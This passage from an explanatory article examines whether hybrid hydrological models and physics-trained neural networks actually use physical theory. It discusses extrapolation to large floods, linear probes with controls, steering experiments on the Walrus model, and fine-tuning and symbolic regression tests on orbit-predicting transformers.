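A test on the parameters would avoid the question of scale. A builder could replace each daily parameter with its average for that catchment, rerun the equations and measure how much worse the predictions get. For the made-up reservoir with its true equations, the predictions would barely change. For the Nonsense hybrid in catchment 73014, they would probably get much worse, because a soil store with a fixed capacity of 83.5 mm would no longer let all new water through. The test would still count a sensible seasonal change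 in a parameter as overriding the theory, so the builder would also have to look at the plots.

### What the equations still contribute

The network rarely overrides the theory completely, and floods larger than any in the training data show what can remain of the theory's influence. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, trained a hybrid model on 531 American catchments, using only years in which the river stayed below its five-year flood, the flow it exceeds about once in five years on average. They tested it on the years with larger floods.

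Their hybrid was Feng and colleagues' model with sixteen copies of HBV. In each copy, two of the 13 parameters could change daily and the rest stayed constant, so the network had less room to override the theory than in the British hybrids.

Over the whole test period, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM alone, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV with constant parameters. The LSTM was also slightly better on flood peaks up to the 25-year flood. Above that, the LSTM and the hybrid had similar errors. Across five random starts and the three highest flood classes, the hybrid had the lower median error in seven cases and the LSTM in three, with four ties. These differences were smaller than those between random starts, so they are only weak evidence for the hybrid. Neither model predicted the largest floods well, with typical errors close to 60%.

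The hybrid's clearest advantage was predicting higher peaks. The trained LSTM could not produce more than 83.9 mm a day however much rain fell, and its highest prediction was 78.9 mm. Baste and colleagues found the same kind of ceiling in Switzerland. In a group of wet catchments in the Pacific Northwest, seven of the ten with the largest errors had floods above the ceiling. The hybrid had no such limit, because a store in HBV can hold any amount of water and has to release what does not evaporate. The LSTM in the hybrid had not removed this property, and could not easily have done so through either kind of daily parameter.

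This advantage requires little hydrology, however. HBV with constant parameters also had no ceiling, and neither would a single-bucket model. The experiment was also deliberately severe, because it excluded the large floods from training. A forecaster would include them, which would raise the LSTM's ceiling but not remove it.

The hybrid had no fast path for storm water, so it spread the runoff from some intense storms over too many days. One of its two daily parameters could have compensated for this, but it reached the end of its permitted range during the heaviest rain. Limits that keep a network from overriding the equations can also prevent it from correcting their errors. In two Oregon floods, more water left the catchment than the rainfall record showed entering it, and a model that conserves water could have made up the difference only from water it had already stored.

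The other argument for hybrids is that they estimate quantities nobody has measured. The sensible British hybrid estimates daily soil water and snow in every catchment without training on soil or snow data. The median correlation between its soil store and that of the same model with constant parameters was 0.96, so in most catchments the LSTM seems to have left the rise and fall of soil water largely unchanged.

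An LSTM without equations can also estimate soil moisture if someone trains a small model, called a probe, to read it from the LSTM's memory cells. Lees and colleagues did this on the same British data and reached a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.86 for the hybrid. Unlike the hybrid, their method needs some soil data to train the probe.

An estimate of an unmeasured quantity can be trusted only as far as the store that produces it still behaves as its name implies. Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored*, call it "risky at best" to claim that a hybrid is interpretable because of the equations its builder prescribed. The Nonsense hybrid also outputs a daily soil-water figure, but in catchment 73014 that figure comes from a store that retains almost none of the water it receives.

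## Looking for the theory inside the network

Tests on inputs and outputs cannot show whether a network computes the reservoir's outflow from storage or from yesterday's outflow and the weather. Researchers therefore also examine the network's hidden states, or retrain it briefly on a new task that needs the same theory.

### Reading a quantity with a linear probe

Suppose a trained network has 64 hidden states. The tester runs it on several years of weather, records the hidden states h for every day, and takes the storage S on the same days from a simulator or from measurements. A linear probe has 64 weights w and a constant b, and fitting it means making the average of

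(w · h + b − S)²

as small as possible. The network's own weights do not change. If w · h + b also matches storage on days left out of the fit, the hidden states contain storage in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers usually keep probes this simple because a more powerful one could calculate storage itself from the traces of past rain in the hidden states.

Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, examined the internal workings of river-flow LSTMs for two catchments, one influenced by snow. They found internal patterns that matched hydrologists' qualitative understanding. Lees and colleagues' 2022 probes for British rivers covered both soil moisture and snow.

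A close match is hard to interpret without controls, because almost anything that remembers the weather also contains storage. Each day the reservoir keeps 95% of its water and gains rain minus evaporation, so

S = (P − E) yesterday + 0.95 × (P − E) the day before + 0.95² × (P − E) the day before that + …

Storage is a weighted sum of past weather, so a linear probe fitted to the weather record, without a network, would recover it almost perfectly. Similarly, even the Nonsense hybrid's soil store agreed with soil moisture.

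A probe on the inputs alone is therefore an essential control. Probing an untrained network of the same design shows how much information passes through random weights. Shuffling the labels, so that each day's hidden states are paired with another day's storage, shows how well the probe can fit labels that don't match the hidden states. *RigidBench* (2026) applied the last two controls to Wan, a video-generation model. Its probes could read objects' positions, and whether they were touching, from Wan's first layer onwards, but velocity remained hard to read.

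A control can also be too weak. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) probed networks trained to predict the next state of simulated gases. In one simulation, the total internal energy is 1.5 times the pressure, summed over the grid, so a linear regression given the pressure at every grid point could compute it exactly. The probe on the best network had a correlation of 0.83 with this energy under new conditions, while a linear regression on the raw inputs reached only 0.32.

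But pressure is one of the inputs. The probe used the same few weights at every grid point and summed the results, while the regression had to fit a separate weight for each of about 65,000 numbers from only a few simulations. The same kind of probe, applied to the raw inputs, should score almost perfectly, with a weight of 1.5 on pressure and zero on everything else.

Even a probe that beats every control shows only that a quantity can be read from the network. In the network that works from yesterday's measured outflow, one hidden state holds today's outflow of 5.15 mm. A probe that multiplies that state by 20 gives the correct storage, 103 mm, although the network never calculates storage.

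### Changing the quantity and following the effect

A tester can change the number that the probe reads and check whether the prediction responds as the theory requires. With k = 20 days, adding 20 mm of storage should raise today's outflow by 1 mm, tomorrow's by 0.95 mm and the next day's by 0.90 mm.

In the network above, raising the probe's reading by 20 mm means raising the hidden state by 1. The predicted outflow then rises from 5.15 to 6.15 mm, which matches Q = S/k. But the next day the network starts again from the measured outflow, and the effect of the extra water disappears. The intervention therefore has to run for at least two days to show that the network does not compute with storage.

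Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, intervened in Walrus, a large network trained to predict the next state of many kinds of physical simulation. They sorted simulations of shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other, into those with vortices and those with smooth flow. They averaged Walrus's hidden states over each group, at the last layer before the output stage, and subtracted:

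vortex direction = average with vortices − average without vortices

They then added or subtracted a multiple of this direction in the hidden states at every step of a new simulation. Subtracting it made existing vortices fade, and adding it when the flow was smooth produced vortices. Adding is the stronger test because Walrus predicts changes between steps, so an intervention that only suppressed those changes could also leave a flow smooth.

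The same method gave directions for diffusion and for the speed of the simulation. The vortex direction also worked in other systems. It produced rotation along shock fronts in a gas, and it turned moving spots into spirals in a simulated chemical reaction, which has no fluid to rotate.

Walrus's predictions clearly depend on these directions, but Fear and colleagues leave open whether the predictions change as the equations of fluid flow require. They judged the results largely by eye. Flows far from forming vortices needed such a large intervention that the velocity and pressure fields became unphysical. In one experiment, subtracting the vortex direction inverted the pressure field instead of flattening it. Because they intervened just before the output stage, the change may have added the appearance of a vortex without involving the earlier layers that model the flow.

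Diffusion would allow a stricter test. One could run the original simulator with a higher diffusion coefficient and compare every field with Walrus's steered prediction.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, in *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, found less clear-cut results in the same model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses hidden states as combinations of a few features, drawn here from a set of more than 20,000. Some features recurred in similar roles across shear-flow simulations, but only intermittently, and they did not neatly match the components into which physicists usually divide a flow. Walrus may therefore respond to a push along one direction without normally handling vortices as a single quantity.

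*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that information about motion is spread over many dimensions in video models. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) pushed a video model's hidden states along directions taken from linear probes, which changed the model's internal representation of physical plausibility. It left the effect on generated video to future work, so it has not shown that changing the representation changes the model's predictions.

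Another option is to delete the readable part of the hidden states and measure how much worse the predictions get, as *RigidBench* does. Deletion can show that the predictions depend on that part, but not that they depend on it in the way the theory specifies.

### A network trained on planetary orbits

Unlike probes and interventions, testing the network on a new task doesn't require a guess about where a quantity sits in the hidden states. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will be, while Newton's law also gives the force on it. If a network predicts orbits using Newton's law, it should need little further training to predict forces.

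Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a transformer of 109 million weights. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and trained the network to predict the next position in each sequence of positions. On new orbits, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead, than if it had assumed the planet stays where it is.

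They then fine-tuned the network to output forces. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the positions and had the network predict the rest. The predictions were poor, even though the true force always points towards the Sun.

They also fine-tuned the model on the size of the force in 9,000 other systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression searches through combinations of variables and operations for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. Here m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass and r the distance between them.

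| Source of the force values | Fitted formula, up to a constant |
| --- | --- |
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Network, sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Network, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Network, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Network, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

As a check, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities and had it copy its answers from the two most similar training cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the method's predictions in all five samples, so the search could find the law.

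In a broader test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each of 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of a system's masses, positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar states.

Vafa and colleagues' explanation is that a network learns only as much about the state as it needs to make its next prediction. They saw the same pattern in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal moves, but when the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves.

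### Was the force missing, or did the test destroy it?

Part of the force task may have been impossible. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, m₁, but m₁ can't be inferred from the positions because a light planet's path around a heavy star hardly depends on it. The method used as a check was given m₁.

Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose paths reveal both masses. The second network did no better, and the fitted formula was m₁/exp(r). In the solar-system test, they had scaled each planet's forces to a maximum of 1, so unknown masses cannot explain that failure either.

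Internò and colleagues raise a different objection, that fine-tuning overwrote what the network had learned. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe to predict the force from the frozen network's activations. On 50 sets of new orbits, the probe's correlation with the true force was 0.91, against 0.45 for a probe on the raw inputs and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning changed the deep layers most, and speed and distance became harder to decode from them. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the Sun.

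Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction. In a supernova simulation that all their networks predicted badly, probes found almost nothing, with correlations of about 0.2 at best, but full fine-tuning reached 0.71. The network had apparently learned the quantity during fine-tuning rather than already representing it.

These results show that the force may have been readable from the network before fine-tuning even if the forces were poor afterward, but they don't show that the network used Newton's law. A probe for force can succeed on a network that predicts orbits in some other way, and the controls for the orbit experiment did not include an untrained network. Even after training on 10,000 orbits, the probe failed on some real planets, with a correlation of only about 0.4 for Venus. The narrow-data explanation also doesn't account for the fitted formulas, since the stars in those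 9,000 systems ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the mass of the Sun.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the original network received its data. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random initial vector, so neighbouring positions started out as unrelated as distant ones. After training, the best linear prediction of position from these vectors had an R² of only 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Representing positions poorly makes it hard for a network to compute anything that depends on distance.

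They trained new networks on continuous coordinates in a simpler setting and varied how many past positions each network received. The table gives the best R² of linear probes.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long history, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler would have done, and this gave better long-range forecasts. With two positions it has little choice but to use the force, since for short time steps of length Δt

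next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and acceleration is force divided by mass. Accurate prediction of orbits therefore does not favour Newton's law over Kepler's ellipses. The amount of history the builder supplies can decide between them.

Other built-in knowledge may also make forces easier to learn. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several orbit networks with only 25 force labels per orbit. They scored the direction of each predicted force by the cosine of its angle to the true force, which is 1 for a perfect match. A plain network scored 0.337. A network that used positions relative to the star, and was also trained to predict how its hidden states change over time, scored 0.544.

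If every arrow were off by the same angle, those scores would correspond to errors of about 70° and 57°, so even the better network was far from Newton's law. The comparison also used only one random start for pretraining.

### When several formulas fit

A fitted formula describes what a network outputs, not how it computes the output. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, call this functional as opposed to mechanistic interpretation. Even as a description, the formula depends on the range of the data. Suppose a network has learned the reservoir's outflow for storage between 90 and 110 mm. Two candidates are

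Q = S/20 and Q = S²/4000 + 2.5

Within that range the two formulas differ by at most 0.025 mm, which is less than most networks' errors. At 300 mm the first gives 15 mm and the second 25 mm, and for an empty reservoir the second still gives 2.5 mm. Symbolic regression would normally select the first because it is shorter, but a formula's brevity is not evidence about what the network computes.

The problem is worse when the network's predictions are poor, because then many formulas fit about equally badly. Vafa and colleagues read their five formulas as a sign that the network applies different laws to different samples, but the formulas may not show that much. In the simulations, planets had at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. With m₁ that small, in solar masses, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) is 0.5403 for every planet, so the search had in effect settled on a constant. The failure to find Newton's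 law is informative, given that the check succeeded, but the particular formulas probably are not.

The same caution applies to the formula cited in support of the network. Internò and colleagues fitted formulas to their probe's output and highlighted one containing the term 0.1/r², which they regard as the recovered law. Their search produced seven candidates, and they chose this one by a score that balances error against length. Two others that they print are 1/(1/r + 1.16) and sin(sin(sin(0.07r) + 0.48)). Both make the force grow with distance over most of the solar system, whereas gravity weakens with distance. The chosen formula also contains sine terms, which they treat as noise, and its inverse-square term shrinks to 0.001 at r = 10. A fairer test would report all the candidates with their errors and compare them at distances outside the fitted range.

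In 2023, Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits, but they had built Newton's laws of motion into it. The network only had to learn the force, which left far fewer formulas to choose from.

### Why there is no single figure for the theory used

Examining a network's internals can distinguish models that input-output tests cannot, as the two-day intervention does for the reservoir. Retraining on forces likewise distinguishes networks that predict orbits equally well. Such results are hard to turn into a percentage of the theory that a network uses, because each number depends heavily on how the tester obtains it.

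Internò and colleagues report a correlation for the force in the orbit network of 0.91 with one linear probe, 0.88 with a small neural network as the probe, 0.96 with a separate linear probe for each time step, and 0.05 after full fine-tuning. The effect of steering depends on the size of the push, and success on a new task depends on the number of labels.

The scores for separate parts of a theory can't be added up to show how much of it a network uses, either. In Liu and colleagues' network with the long history, probes could read the ellipse almost perfectly and the force fairly well, although either would be enough to predict the orbit. The same problem arises in the reservoir example, which has no measurement error. The network that works from yesterday's outflow relies on both the water balance and the drainage rule, combined into one formula. It would score as using the whole theory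 if we counted equations, but none of it if we tested for storage.
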